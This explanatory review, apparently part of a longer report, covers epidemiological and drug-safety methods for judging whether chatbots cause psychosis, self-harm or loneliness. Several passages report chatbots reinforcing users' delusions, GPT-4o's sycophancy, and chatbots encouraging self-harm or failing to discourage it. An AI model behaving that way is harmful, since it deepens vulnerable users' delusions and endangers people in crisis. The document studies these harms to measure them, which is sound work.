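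Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same data to study whether delusions came from the user, the chatbot or both. Their model treats each delusional message as a push whose influence fades with every turn. For a user's next message,

log-odds of delusion = baseline + β₁ × (remaining influence of the chatbot's messages) + β₂ × (remaining influence of the user's own messages)

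A matching equation predicts the chatbot's next message. The model fitted the data much better when it let chatbots influence users. Users had a stronger immediate influence on chatbots (a coefficient of 5.68) than chatbots had on users (1.25), but users' influence faded faster, with a half-life of 0.46 turns against 0.81. After about two turns, the chatbots' influence was larger. Chatbots' influence on their own later messages lasted longer still, with a half-life of 2.5 turns.

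Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a message from earlier ones doesn't prove that the earlier ones caused it. If a user is becoming manic over an evening, the chatbot's replies will reflect the user's state, so they may help predict the user's next message even if they don't affect the user. The labels could also exaggerate the connection, because the language model's input for each label included the three preceding messages. A delusional reply from the chatbot could therefore make the model more likely to label the user's next message delusional.

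*DelusionEval* (2026) tests chatbots because its researchers consider it unethical to study these harms by experimenting on users. It gives newer models 589 different conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals. It found that current chatbots still show behaviours associated with such spirals. The test compares models fairly because they all receive the same histories, but it can't show whether a better reply would have changed what happened to the user.

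### How many cases would happen anyway?

Ordinary rates of illness give a rough idea of how many cases would be coincidences. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated that 26.6 per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). For a chatbot with a billion weekly users, slightly more than ChatGPT has, that gives

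1,000,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 = 266,000 new cases a year

or about 5,100 a week. Nearly all of these people would have used the chatbot in the week or so before they became ill. By comparison, the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals by June 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*. That is fewer than the 730 or so users we would expect to develop a psychotic disorder by coincidence in a single day.

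The 450 accounts may still be more than coincidences. If chatbots raised the risk of psychosis by 1%, they would cause about 2,700 extra cases a year, far more than anyone has collected, but the increase would be too small to see in the overall total.

The expected number is also uncertain, because most of the studies that Jongsma and colleagues reviewed were European and the rates varied greatly. *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* found that the rate in south-east London rose from 49.4 to 63.1 per 100,000 in about ten years, well before ChatGPT existed. The rate also depends on age. In a rural part of England, half of the patients were under 24 when they first sought help, according to *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders*. If a chatbot's users are younger than the general population, more of them will develop psychosis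 by coincidence than the average rate implies. Researchers therefore need an expected number for people of the same age as the chatbot's users, in the same place and year.

### Reports without a denominator

A spontaneous report is one that someone chooses to send in. Some important drug warnings began with such reports, and the United States collects them for vaccines through a system called VAERS. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for AI, in which people would report problems with a particular system and an organisation would look for patterns. They note that public complaints helped OpenAI notice GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. But sycophancy is funny and easy to demonstrate on social media, while a failure that affects a few isolated people may never attract attention there.

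Drug-safety analysts use disproportionality analysis to check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a product. A national scheme that collects reports about chatbots could use the same method.

| | Reports of psychosis | Other reports | All reports | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 940 | 1,000 | 100 million |
| All other chatbots | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 | 150 million |

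The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = (60 / 1,000) / (90 / 9,000) = 6

The last column shows that Chatbot A and the other chatbots both have 0.6 reports of psychosis per million users. Psychosis makes up a larger share of the reports about Chatbot A (6%, compared with 1% for the others) only because its users send in fewer complaints about other things. Reporting schemes usually lack the last column, and without it, such a difference in shares would normally justify an investigation.

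Even 0.6 per million is a rate of reporting, not a risk. If one case in ten leads to a report, the true figure is 6 per million, and many of those cases would have happened without the product. A newspaper story about Chatbot A could double the number of reports. Disproportionality can suggest where to look, but it can't show that a product is dangerous or how dangerous it is.

### Separating harm from use

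News-based databases of AI incidents have the same weakness. Two research groups published frameworks in 2026 that start from roughly this relationship:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Mengesha and colleagues separately estimate the trends in use and harm per use, and sort each problem into one of four categories. For example, a problem is "escalating" if both are rising and "mitigating" if use is rising while harm per use is falling.

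They illustrate this with conversations in which American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million. But the share of these bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, so they classify the problem as "mitigating" under their framework. When they allowed for uncertainty, the probability was 59% for "mitigating", 10% for "escalating" and 32% for "unclassifiable".

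"Harm" in this example means a bad response, so the estimate doesn't show whether fewer users hurt themselves. It also depends heavily on figures from OpenAI, which the researchers apply to every chatbot. The improvement figure comes from OpenAI's tests on deliberately challenging conversations, and bad responses may be less common in ordinary ones. To estimate the number of conversations, the researchers applied OpenAI's 0.15% rate of suicidal planning or intent, published in October 2025, to both 2024 and 2025. If users became more willing to confide in chatbots between those years, the estimate wouldn't reflect that change.

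The example shows how misleading raw counts can be. In one database, the estimated number of harms rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, mostly because of two entries. One of them was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. In the OECD's monitor, matching entries rose from 8 to 77, but after removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers were left with one person in 2024 and four in 2025.

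These databases can also record a study of harm as an incident. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) does this with the Danish record study, and states that chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health, which the study does not claim.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a framework on self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report collisions and the miles their cars drive. The news-based database contained 75 incidents over more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. The researchers concluded that statistical models of such data can't determine risk, even after correcting for delays, use and media attention. They recommend that experts use the models to help judge what phase a problem is in, such as "rare" or "rapidly expanding".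 Those judgments may be enough to decide which harms to study first, but chatbots have no equivalent of California's collision records to check them against.

### Testing a suspicion

Once reports or case series have raised a suspicion, researchers can test it without following millions of people closely. In a nested case-control study, they start with a large group, such as ten million users who have agreed to let researchers link their logs to hospital records. Whenever someone in the group develops psychosis, the researchers randomly choose, say, four controls of the same age and sex who have not developed it by that date. They compare the patient's earlier logs with those of the controls.

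Suppose 1,000 users develop psychosis. Between twelve and six months before diagnosis, 300 of them used the chatbot most nights, as did 1,000 of the 4,000 controls over the same dates. The odds ratio is

(300 / 700) / (1,000 / 3,000) = 1.29

With controls chosen this way, the odds ratio estimates how many times higher the rate of psychosis is among people who use the chatbot most nights. The researchers have to read only 5,000 people's logs, so they can collect details such as cannabis use and family history, which they still need to adjust for.

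The choice of dates matters because people may use chatbots more once a crisis has begun. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began to spend most evenings with an AI chatbot after being diagnosed with psychosis. In the example, perhaps 450 of the 1,000 patients used the chatbot most nights in the final month before diagnosis. Using that month would raise the odds ratio to 2.5, but much of the increase could be due to reverse causation. Ignoring the last six months before diagnosis reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because early symptoms can appear years before a diagnosis.

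A case-crossover study uses only people who had the event and compares each person's exposure just before it with their exposure at an earlier time. Researchers could take 500 people who went to hospital after harming themselves and check whether each had a chatbot conversation of over two hours on the day before the injury, and on the same weekday a week earlier. Suppose 150 had one only on the day before the injury and 60 only on the earlier day. The odds ratio is 150 / 60 = 2.5. The other 290 people don't affect it, because their exposure was the same on both days.

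A crisis that starts within the week can bias this comparison, though personality, family history and anything else that stays the same all week can't. If 90 of the 150 people turned to the chatbot because they were already in crisis, removing them leaves 60 people on each side, and the apparent effect disappears. The logs may show whether the crisis or the chatbot use came first in some cases, but they can't if someone was in distress for hours before typing anything. It would be safer to study an exposure that users don't control, such as whether a gradual rollout had already moved them to a new model version.

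The self-controlled case series also includes only people who had the event, but it follows them for longer and compares the rate of events in exposed and unexposed time. Suppose 1,200 people started a companion app and each had one psychiatric emergency within 180 days before or after starting.

| Period | Days | Emergencies | Emergencies per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before starting | 30 | 170 | 5.7 |
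| First 30 days with the app | 30 | 150 | 5.0 |
| All other days | 300 | 880 | 2.9 |

The rate was higher in the month before people started using the app than in their first 30 days with it. They seem to have downloaded the app during a bad period that had already begun, so the analyst has no good reason to blame the app for the high rate afterwards. Comparing the first 30 days with all the other time would be misleading, because the rate ratio of 5.0 / 3.2 = 1.6 makes the app seem dangerous.

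The method normally requires that an emergency doesn't change a person's later exposure. This assumption fails if people start using the app because they have just left hospital. The method also needs a reasonably exact event date. Both self-controlled designs therefore suit sudden events such as self-harm better than psychosis, which often develops slowly. A planned study described in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* will compare patients' chats with their psychiatric history and treatment records. If these records include exact dates, researchers could use each patient's earlier weeks as a comparison.

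### How large a study has to be

For a study that compares exposed and unexposed people, the number of events needed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect is approximately

events = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (p × (1 − p) × (ln RR)²)

where p is the share of people exposed and RR is the risk ratio, meaning the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. The table assumes that 25 in 100,000 unexposed people have the event each year, close to the rate for psychosis. A person-year is one person followed for one year.

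| Effect of the exposure | Share exposed | Events needed | Person-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the risk | 50% | 65 | 170,000 |
| Raises the risk by 20% | 50% | 940 | 3.4 million |
| Raises the risk by 20% | 10% | 2,600 | 10 million |

The Danish region has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Even if half of them used a chatbot and every case reached the records, they would need almost five years to accumulate 3.4 million person-years. A billion users accumulate that much in about 30 hours. Companies therefore have more than enough exposure data, but they lack the medical outcomes.

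A modest confounder could produce a 20% difference in the rate of psychosis between heavy and light chatbot users, however large the study. If a family history of psychosis triples the risk and is present in 20% of heavy users but only 8% of light users, heavy users will have a rate about 21% higher (1.40 / 1.16 = 1.21) even if the chatbot has no effect. To detect small effects on rare events, a study therefore needs both a large sample and exposure that varies for reasons unrelated to users' vulnerability, as in a random rollout.

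### What a population risk says about one person

Suppose a sound study finds 30 cases of psychosis per 100,000 users of a chatbot and establishes that there would have been 25 without it. Someone who became ill while using it may want to know whether the chatbot was to blame. The usual calculation divides the excess by the total:

(RR − 1) / RR = (1.2 − 1) / 1.2 = 17%

If the product had doubled the risk of the illness, there would be a 50% chance that it caused a given user's case. Some courts therefore treat a doubled risk as the threshold for finding that a product more likely than not caused a person's illness.

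The rule can be too strict, because the excess is the smallest number of cases the chatbot could have caused. It might have caused 15 cases and prevented 10 others, perhaps by persuading people to see a doctor. The total would still be 30, but the chatbot would have caused half of them. It might also have brought illness forward by several months in people who would have become ill later that year. A year-end count would show no excess from those cases, although the chatbot harmed each of these people. With a risk ratio of 1.2, the data alone are compatible with the chatbot having caused anywhere from 17% to 100% of the 30 cases.

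If the risk ratio is above 2 and free of bias, the chatbot caused more than half of the cases among its users. But that proportion is an average. The chatbot might multiply the risk by five in people with bipolar disorder and not raise it in anyone else, so a patient's history could matter more than the overall ratio in judging whether the chatbot caused their case.

An illness can also have several causes at once. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause. If the drugs and the chatbot were both necessary for an episode, each of them caused it, and it makes no sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%. Dated logs may help clarify the chatbot's role. If the delusion appears in the patient's messages before the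 chatbot said anything to encourage it, the chatbot probably didn't start it, though it may have prolonged it.

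## How reliable have these methods been in drug safety?

Drug regulators have relied on case reports, cohort studies and nested case-control studies for decades, and large randomised trials have sometimes shown later whether the findings were right. These methods have a mixed record. They helped establish that one painkiller caused heart attacks, but this took years. They also led to concern that a stop-smoking drug might increase the risk of suicide, which a trial did not confirm.

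### Rofecoxib: a real harm, confirmed late

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, in 1999. A large randomised trial called VIGOR soon found that people taking a high dose had five times as many heart attacks as people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them.

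Observational data could help here, because they included people who took neither drug. But the studies disagreed about whether naproxen protected the heart, with three finding that it did and three that it didn't. Some linked high doses of rofecoxib to heart disease, while another found no increase but did not look at high doses separately. Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004. The FDA said at the time that the safety board of a long-term placebo trial had recommended stopping the trial because of heart attacks and strokes.

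The most informative observational study, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), came out a few months later. It was a nested case-control study of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan who had taken painkillers of this general type. It compared 8,143 people who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with about four controls each. The odds of these events were 1.59 times as high with rofecoxib as with celecoxib, a similar drug (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.32), and 3.58 times as high at large doses of rofecoxib (1.27 to 10.11). The study found no protective effect from naproxen.

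The study reached the right answer, but its data ended in December 2001, almost three years before rofecoxib's withdrawal. Readers also had reasons to doubt it when it appeared. Only 68 of the 8,143 patients were taking rofecoxib, ten of them at high doses. The odds ratio for rofecoxib users compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers was 1.34, with a confidence interval (0.98 to 1.82) that included 1, the value for no effect. The ratio was larger in the comparison with celecoxib partly because celecoxib users seemed to have less heart disease than past users, a difference that chance or confounding could have produced.

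### Varenicline: an alarm that a trial did not confirm

Varenicline, sold as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. After it went on sale in the US in 2006, the FDA received reports of suicidal thoughts and aggressive and erratic behaviour in people taking it. In its *Early Communication About an Ongoing Safety Review*, the agency stressed that it had not concluded that the drug caused them. Case reports led the FDA to require a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, in 2009 (FDA, 2016).

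In *Suicidal Behavior and Depression in Smoking Cessation Treatments*, Moore, Furberg and colleagues (2011) analysed the serious reports the FDA had received by September 2010. Depression or suicidal behaviour appeared in 31% of the reports about varenicline, compared with 5% of those about nicotine replacement, an odds ratio of 8.4. They concluded that varenicline was unsuitable as a first choice.

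They also compared reports of headache and pain, which none of the stop-smoking drugs was clearly known to cause, and found no significant difference between the drugs. They took this as evidence that their method detected real differences. But publicity about suicide would prompt people to report suicidal thoughts rather than headaches, so this check couldn't reveal the most important bias.

Cohort studies produced very different results. In one FDA-sponsored study, researchers matched 14,131 veterans taking varenicline with the same number using nicotine replacement. Within 30 days, 16 of the varenicline users and 21 of the nicotine replacement users were admitted to hospital for psychiatric reasons, a ratio of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.46). A similar study in the military health system found 18 admissions among varenicline users and 16 among nicotine replacement users in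 11,978 matched pairs. The FDA's *Safety review update of Chantix (varenicline) and risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* (2011) explains that the agency kept the warning because the studies were too small to assess rare events and missed any that didn't lead to a hospital admission.

By 2015 there were four such studies, each with at least 10,000 varenicline users, but the FDA (2015) still did not trust them. The largest used data from after the first reports became public, when doctors may have started giving varenicline to healthier patients and nicotine replacement to people with a psychiatric history. A safety warning can therefore make a product look safer in later data. If news about "AI psychosis" leads families and therapists to keep vulnerable people away from chatbots, later studies could make chatbots look safer than they are.

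Kotz, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2015), in *Cardiovascular and neuropsychiatric risks of varenicline*, studied 164,766 patients in England. They found that, after adjustment, people taking varenicline had 0.56 times the self-harm rate of people using nicotine replacement. The varenicline group also had 0.61 times the rate of heart failure and 0.62 times the rate of stroke within six months.

Those last two figures are suspicious. Varenicline helps more people quit than nicotine replacement does, but the difference is too small to explain them. In a later trial, 38% of smokers without psychiatric disorders had stopped by weeks 9 to 12 on varenicline, compared with 26% on a nicotine patch. Even if quitting removed all risk of heart failure immediately, that difference would cut the rate by only 16% (0.62 / 0.74 = 0.84). The nicotine replacement group was older, poorer and sicker, and the more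 likely explanation is that the adjustment didn't remove all of that difference.

The FDA had required the manufacturers of varenicline and bupropion, another stop-smoking drug, to run this trial, called EAGLES. *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016) describes how the trial randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to one of those two drugs, a nicotine patch or a placebo. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking what. The table shows how many had a moderate or severe psychiatric side effect.

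| | Varenicline | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers without a psychiatric disorder | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Smokers with a psychiatric disorder | 6.5% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

Combining the two groups gives 4.0% for varenicline and 3.9% for the patch. The spontaneous reports had made the risk look much larger than it was. The cohort studies had correctly found no large increase, although the 44% reduction in self-harm that Kotz and colleagues found was probably too large to be real. EAGLES measured a broader range of symptoms, so its result is not directly comparable with theirs.

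EAGLES didn't rule out a small harm to people with psychiatric disorders. The confidence interval for the difference from placebo in that group ran from 0.4 percentage points fewer events to 3.6 more. The trial also admitted only patients whose condition was stable and whom the researchers did not consider at high risk of suicide. In September 2016, ten of the FDA's advisers voted to remove the boxed warning, four to modify it and five to keep it, according to The Hospitalist. The FDA removed it that December.

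The warning lasted seven years and probably did some harm. Varenicline was the most effective treatment in EAGLES, and Anthenelli and colleagues note that fear of side effects had made doctors reluctant to prescribe such drugs to smokers.

### GLP-1 drugs: agreement after two and a half years

GLP-1 drugs such as Wegovy lower blood sugar and reduce appetite. Those approved for weight loss carried a warning about suicidal thoughts from the start, because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. A Reuters review, cited in KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*, found that the FDA had received 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in people taking these or similar drugs between 2010 and 2023.

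The FDA began a further investigation in July 2023. Individual trials had too few cases for a precise estimate, so the agency pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients. It also used insurance claims to compare 1.16 million people with diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who started another type of diabetes drug. The pooled trials showed no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and the claims showed no increase in deliberate self-harm. In January 2026, the FDA asked the manufacturers to remove the warning (FDA, 2026).

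This is the most encouraging of these cases for observational research, because a cohort study with an active comparator agreed with randomised evidence. But the study's participants all had diabetes, so it is weaker evidence about people who take the drugs only to lose weight. The FDA's announcement also includes no risk ratios or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how large an increase in risk would still be compatible with the data.

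### Thirty-two trials and their imitations

Famous cases may not be typical. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2023) reports a more systematic test of target trial emulation, from the RCT-DUPLICATE project. The researchers chose 32 drug trials and tried to reproduce each with US insurance claims, registering every protocol before they analysed the outcomes. They compared people who had just started one drug with people who had just started another, and balanced the groups on more than 100 characteristics.

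| Agreement with the trials | All 32 | 16 close imitations | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between results (1 is perfect) | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate inside the trial's confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

Adjustment worked well in some cases. In LEADER, a diabetes trial, the treated patients had 0.87 times the control group's rate of heart attacks and similar events. The raw insurance data gave a ratio of 0.57, which greatly overstated the drug's benefit, but adjustment brought it to 0.82. The researchers also estimated two ratios before the trials had reported. Their estimates were 0.91 and 1.35, and the trials found 0.98 and 1.28.

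However, the researchers picked trials that they expected to be able to reproduce, and decided after the fact which imitations were close. The overall correlation also depends on a few extreme results, and leaving out one or two of them lowers it to as little as 0.44. *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Kumar, Guss and colleagues, 2020) compared a US cancer database with 141 trials, and the results for survival agreed in as few as 56% of cases.

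For chatbots, the size of the errors matters more than the correlation. In RCT-DUPLICATE, an emulation's result could differ from its trial's by a factor of almost 1.5 in either direction, though some of that was chance. Three emulations had no good comparison drug, so the comparison group was people taking a much cheaper class of drugs, who were probably poorer in ways that insurance data don't record. These emulations showed apparent benefits of 10%, 11% and 19%, while the corresponding trials showed almost no effect.

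An error of that size could easily create a false 20% increase in psychosis among chatbot users or hide a real one. The emulated trial of AI use and depression by Perlis and colleagues also imitates a randomized trial much less closely than the close imitations in RCT-DUPLICATE do, because it relied on self-reported use, included people who were already using AI, and lost many participants to dropout.

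### Recalibrating with harmless exposures

If a study finds an effect for a negative control, such as a chatbot reply that nobody saw, the cause must be bias or chance. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) tested three common designs (cohort, case-control and self-controlled case series) on negative controls, which were drugs that nobody believed to cause the outcome in question. If chance were the only source of error, about 5% of these drugs should have shown a statistically significant effect, but the actual share was far higher. The researchers estimated that at least 54% of the significant findings in the published literature would lose their significance after correction for this bias.

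Their correction, called empirical calibration, uses the results for the harmless drugs to measure how wrong a design tends to be. Suppose researchers find that people who use a chatbot most nights have 1.29 times the rate of psychiatric emergencies of other users, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.51. They then repeat the analysis for 50 harmless exposures. Instead of averaging 1, the ratios average 1.16, and they vary from one exposure to another by more than chance would explain. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for ratios, the average error is 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The corrected test is

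z = (ln 1.29 − average error) / √(SD of errors² + standard error²)

= (0.255 − 0.15) / √(0.10² + 0.08²) = 0.82

Without the correction, z would be 0.255 / 0.08 = 3.2, and a result that extreme would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. The correction raises the p-value to about 0.41, so chance and bias could easily explain the result. If the bias is the same size whatever the true effect, the calibrated estimate is 1.11, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.43. The study no longer shows a harm, but it doesn't rule one out.

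Negative controls work only if the harmless exposures have the same kinds of bias as the one being studied. The headache reports in the varenicline study did not meet this condition. A control can also fail when the main estimate is accurate. In RCT-DUPLICATE, 29 of 35 control outcomes came out as expected, but five of the six emulations whose controls failed still agreed well with their trials.

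### Negative controls for chatbot studies

The simplest negative control for a chatbot study is an outcome that occurred before the person first used the chatbot. Suppose that people who later used a companion app most nights had 1.25 times as many psychiatric emergencies as other users in the three months before they installed it. The app can't have caused that difference. If the ratio after installation is 1.29, nearly all of the excess existed before they used the app.

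This check needs health records from before the first session. It also fails if the researchers have already adjusted for emergencies in those three months, because the adjustment would remove the difference they are looking for. Like the Replika study, it would miss a crisis that began just as someone started using the app.

Researchers could also use other apps as harmless exposures. If volunteers share their phone records, researchers can repeat the same analysis for late-night use of weather, map and calculator apps. People who can't sleep may use all of these more, so an association between late-night map use and depression would reveal confounding by insomnia. With several dozen such apps, researchers could calibrate their results as Schuemie and colleagues did. Social media would be a poor choice because it may itself affect mood.

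But people don't use calculator apps for company. Researchers who use these apps as controls may detect the bias from insomnia but miss the bias from loneliness, which is probably more important for a companion app. A better control for loneliness would be something lonely people do more often that can't plausibly harm them, or a fact about their past. For example, if heavy users were more likely to have lost a parent in childhood, researchers would know that the groups differed in a way that could affect depression.

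A control like this can change a result considerably, as the varenicline data show. Varenicline was unlikely to have much effect on heart failure in six months, so heart failure can serve as a rough negative control, although Kotz and colleagues did not use it as one. Dividing the ratio for self-harm by the ratio for heart failure gives 0.56 / 0.61 = 0.92. This correction is crude because heart failure and self-harm have different causes, but it removes most of the apparent protection and brings the result closer to that of EAGLES.

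### How strong would a confounder have to be?

When no suitable negative control exists, researchers can at least calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017) proposed a measure called the E-value for this in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. For a risk ratio (RR) above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 1.29, this gives

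1.29 + √(1.29 × 0.29) = 1.90

A confounder could therefore explain the whole association if, beyond what the researchers had already adjusted for, it were 1.9 times as common among exposed people and multiplied the risk by 1.9. A confounder with a weaker link to either the exposure or the outcome would need a stronger link to the other. Researchers can also apply the formula to the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. For the interval of 1.10 to 1.51 in the calibration example, this gives an E-value of 1.43, so a fairly weak confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

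An odds ratio sometimes needs converting first. For a rare outcome such as psychosis, it is close to the risk ratio, so the 1.29 in the invented case-control study of psychosis can go straight into the formula. The survey by Perlis and colleagues also found an odds ratio of 1.29, but its outcome, at least moderate depression, affected 25.9% of the comparison group. For common outcomes, VanderWeele and Ding suggest using the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio. That gives 1.14 and an E-value of 1.53. If the risk in the comparison group is known, a more exact conversion is

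RR = OR / (1 − p + p × OR) = 1.29 / (0.741 + 0.259 × 1.29) = 1.20

where OR is the odds ratio and p is that risk. The E-value is then 1.69. In either case, the survey's result is easier to explain away than an E-value of 1.90 would suggest.

A confounder could certainly be associated with the outcome by a ratio of 1.9. In the military study of varenicline, 43 of the 55 psychiatric admissions were of people with a psychiatric diagnosis in the previous year. They were less than half of the participants, so their rate of admission must have been at least 3.6 times that of the others (43 / 12). We know much less about how common such diagnoses are among heavy chatbot users, so researchers should ask about them.

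A small E-value doesn't prove that confounding explains the result, because it is calculated for the worst case. A confounder that is 1.9 times as common in heavy users as in others, and that multiplies the risk by 1.9, can explain a risk ratio of 1.29 only if every heavy user has it. If 20% of heavy users and 10.5% of the others have it, it produces a ratio of only about 1.08.

A large E-value also doesn't prove that a result is sound. For a protective association, the formula uses the inverse of the ratio, so the 0.56 that Kotz and colleagues found for self-harm has an E-value of about 3. They used a related calculation and concluded that confounding was very unlikely to be hiding a harm. They were probably right, but confounding probably still explained most of the apparent protection. Several modest confounders can together have the same effect as one strong one. The E-value also covers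 only confounding, not reverse causation, dropout or errors in measuring who used what.

### Where chatbots differ from drugs

Researchers who study medicines usually have a prescription record. The databases in RCT-DUPLICATE held the date, dose and quantity of each drug a patient collected, along with the patient's diagnoses and hospital visits. No prescription links a chatbot company's logs to its users' medical records, and no doctor has written down why they started using the chatbot.

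A chatbot also has no fixed dose. In the rofecoxib study, risk was higher at higher doses, which made a causal explanation more convincing. Even with a drug, the researchers had to review prescription histories to work out the real doses, because some patients took two tablets or cut one in half. Counting hours or messages with a chatbot treats time spent fixing a spreadsheet the same as time spent discussing a conspiracy. People may also use a chatbot more as they get worse, so greater harm with heavier use would be weaker evidence of causation than greater harm at higher doses is for a drug.

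Rofecoxib was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so old data still applied to the drug people were taking. AI models change much faster. The FDA's investigation of GLP-1 drugs took 30 months, while ChatGPT offered GPT-4o for only about 21 months. A review at that speed would have ended after ChatGPT stopped offering the model. It could still have helped developers decide how to train later models, but only if researchers knew which behaviours had caused the harm.

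People may use a companion app because they are lonely or distressed, and loneliness or distress may also be the harm that researchers are looking for. Patients also take medicines because of symptoms, but drug researchers can often compare two drugs for the same condition. A patient's choice between two diabetes drugs, for example, may have little to do with their risk of suicide.

Comparing people with themselves doesn't always solve this problem. *Risk of neuropsychiatric and cardiovascular adverse events following treatment with varenicline*, a case-crossover study of 282,429 British smokers, found that people were more likely to have used nicotine replacement in the 90 days before a heart attack than in the 90 days before that (odds ratio 1.40). Nicotine replacement may have caused the increase in heart attacks, but some smokers may have tried to quit because they already had chest pain.

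The biggest difference is that drug companies must run trials before selling a new drug, while general chatbots reach the public without any equivalent test of their effects on health. When doubts arose about GLP-1 drugs, the FDA could pool 91 existing trials, and for varenicline it could order a new one. Blinding is also harder with chatbots because people know whether they are talking to one, although they don't have to be told which version. But an AI company can randomly assign two versions of a model to millions of users with a software setting, whereas EAGLES, the varenicline trial, needed 140 clinics in 16 countries and took more than three years.

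## Do observational studies and randomised experiments agree on mental health?

Several research teams have run randomised trials of how chatbots affect mood or loneliness, nearly all with paid volunteers. The trials compared very different things, and some of the most quoted findings come from non-randomised parts of a trial, so the results seem to conflict with one another and with the surveys.

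### Time spent in the OpenAI and MIT trial

The widely repeated claim that heavy use of ChatGPT makes people lonely comes largely from two studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published together in March 2025. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. It focused on voice mode and its heaviest users, and found that a small group of people accounted for much of the emotional conversation.

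The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a 28-day trial that 981 people completed. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, but did not assign how long people talked. Those who talked for longer were lonelier at the end, after adjustment for their loneliness at the start (a regression coefficient of 0.03), and socialised less (−0.05).

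This comparison is observational even though it comes from a trial, so the random assignment of voices and topics does not protect it from confounding. The teams' joint announcement, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), describes the links with extended use as correlations. There are also signs of selection, as people who socialised less before the trial tended to use the chatbot more during it, although the correlation was weak (−0.09). Adjusting for the starting score helps with selection, but does not account for things that happen to people during the trial.

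The range of use was also narrow. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Even if longer use caused loneliness in this group, we would learn little about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

The randomised comparisons have a different problem because they adjust for time spent talking, which the assignment itself changed. People with the neutral voice talked for 5.56 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people with text. After Fang and colleagues adjusted for time, the neutral-voice group was slightly less lonely than the text group (−0.04). But if each extra minute a day raised loneliness by 0.03, the extra 1.21 minutes would add 0.036 and cancel nearly all of the benefit, and the adjustment would hide this.

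Phang and colleagues report that the teams recruited 2,539 people, but only 981 completed the study. Participants were less lonely on average after four weeks, but all of them used a chatbot, so the improvement could be due to the season rather than the AI.

### Two weeks without AI

The deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues has a better comparison for this purpose, because the control group gave up AI for only one of the fourteen days. The estimated reduction in loneliness was 0.10 standard deviations of the pre-trial scores, and the published p-value implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. The team had planned for a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.3 or more, and statistically significant results from a study that small often overestimate the effect.

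The 0.16 measured two weeks later comes from a single survey, while the 0.10 is an average of several surveys during the fortnight. The interval for the later figure is about 0.03 to 0.30, so the apparent growth could easily be chance. It is also unclear what would have sustained the effect. The fourteen-day group said they were still using AI less, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the difference between the groups was not significant.

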